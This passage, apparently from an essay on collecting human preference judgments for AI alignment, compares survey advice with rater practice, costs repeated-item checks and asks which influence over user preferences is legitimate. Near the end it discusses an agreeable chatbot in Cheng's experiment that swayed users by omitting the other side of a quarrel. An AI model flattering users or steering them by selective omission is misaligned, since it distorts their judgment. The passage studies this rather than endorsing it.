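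| Ask about the parts before the whole (Gregory and colleagues) | Score accuracy, completeness and clarity separately (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Gregory's respondents weighed the parts themselves, but raters who must give one overall score would be told what to put first |
| Practise on a familiar decision (the oyster managers) | Train raters to follow a rule (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | The managers practised expressing their own values, while the raters learn to suit an algorithm |
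| Keep refusals to a minimum (Gregory and colleagues) | Offer "unsure" and don't penalise it (Ghafouri and colleagues) | The advice is opposite |
| Decide whether the aim is prediction or design (the building code) | No direct counterpart | Keswani and colleagues come closest, by asking which of a person's changing preferences a system should follow |

The conflict over refusals comes from different worries. Gregory and his colleagues worried that a refusal could hide a real value. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that people with no view who must pick something will be recorded as having one. A rater who answers "unsure" could have a real value or no view, and a developer would have to ask which.

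Repeated items and reworded pairs find unreliable answers but, unlike the advice in the table, do not improve them. They are also cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't simply remember their answers. At 50 cents a judgment, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project of 10,000 judgments. Rewording 10% to 15% of the items mainly takes the time of whoever writes the new versions. A full check, in which the same people judge 20% to 30% of the items again a week or two later, would raise costs by half or more.

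Deliberation takes the most time and is the closest to what the architects of the 1990s had in mind. Wu recommends it but did not test it. Deliberation could create agreement as well as reveal it, as discussion may have done among the summarisation researchers.

### Which influence is legitimate?

Most of these remedies try to keep the questioner's influence out of the answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, published in July 2026, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems shape preferences and propose to govern how they do it, as Gregory and his colleagues wanted to do for surveys. The proposal requires some way to tell good influence from bad, which is difficult even when no AI system is involved.

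Among the 404 people who chose between kidney patients, 196 belonged to groups whose choices depended on fewer facts as the sessions went on. If they were tired, a system should follow their earlier, fuller judgments, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The choices look the same in both cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. But Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they had never made, so stated reasons may not show which explanation is right.

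Asking whether people approve of the result doesn't help, as Bob's example shows, and the eight goals that Carroll and colleagues compared still require someone's judgment. One could instead judge the influence by whether the person knows about it, can refuse it and has the relevant facts. That standard would rule out the altered questionnaires in Malmö and a news feed that provokes its readers in order to get clicks later, but it would allow a tutor or a candid doctor.

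The agreeable chatbot in Cheng's experiment is a harder case. Its users knew they were talking to an AI and could stop at any time, and it may have influenced them mostly by leaving out the other side of the quarrel. A rule that treats this influence as illegitimate has to cover omissions, and someone must decide which of the omitted things the user needed to hear.
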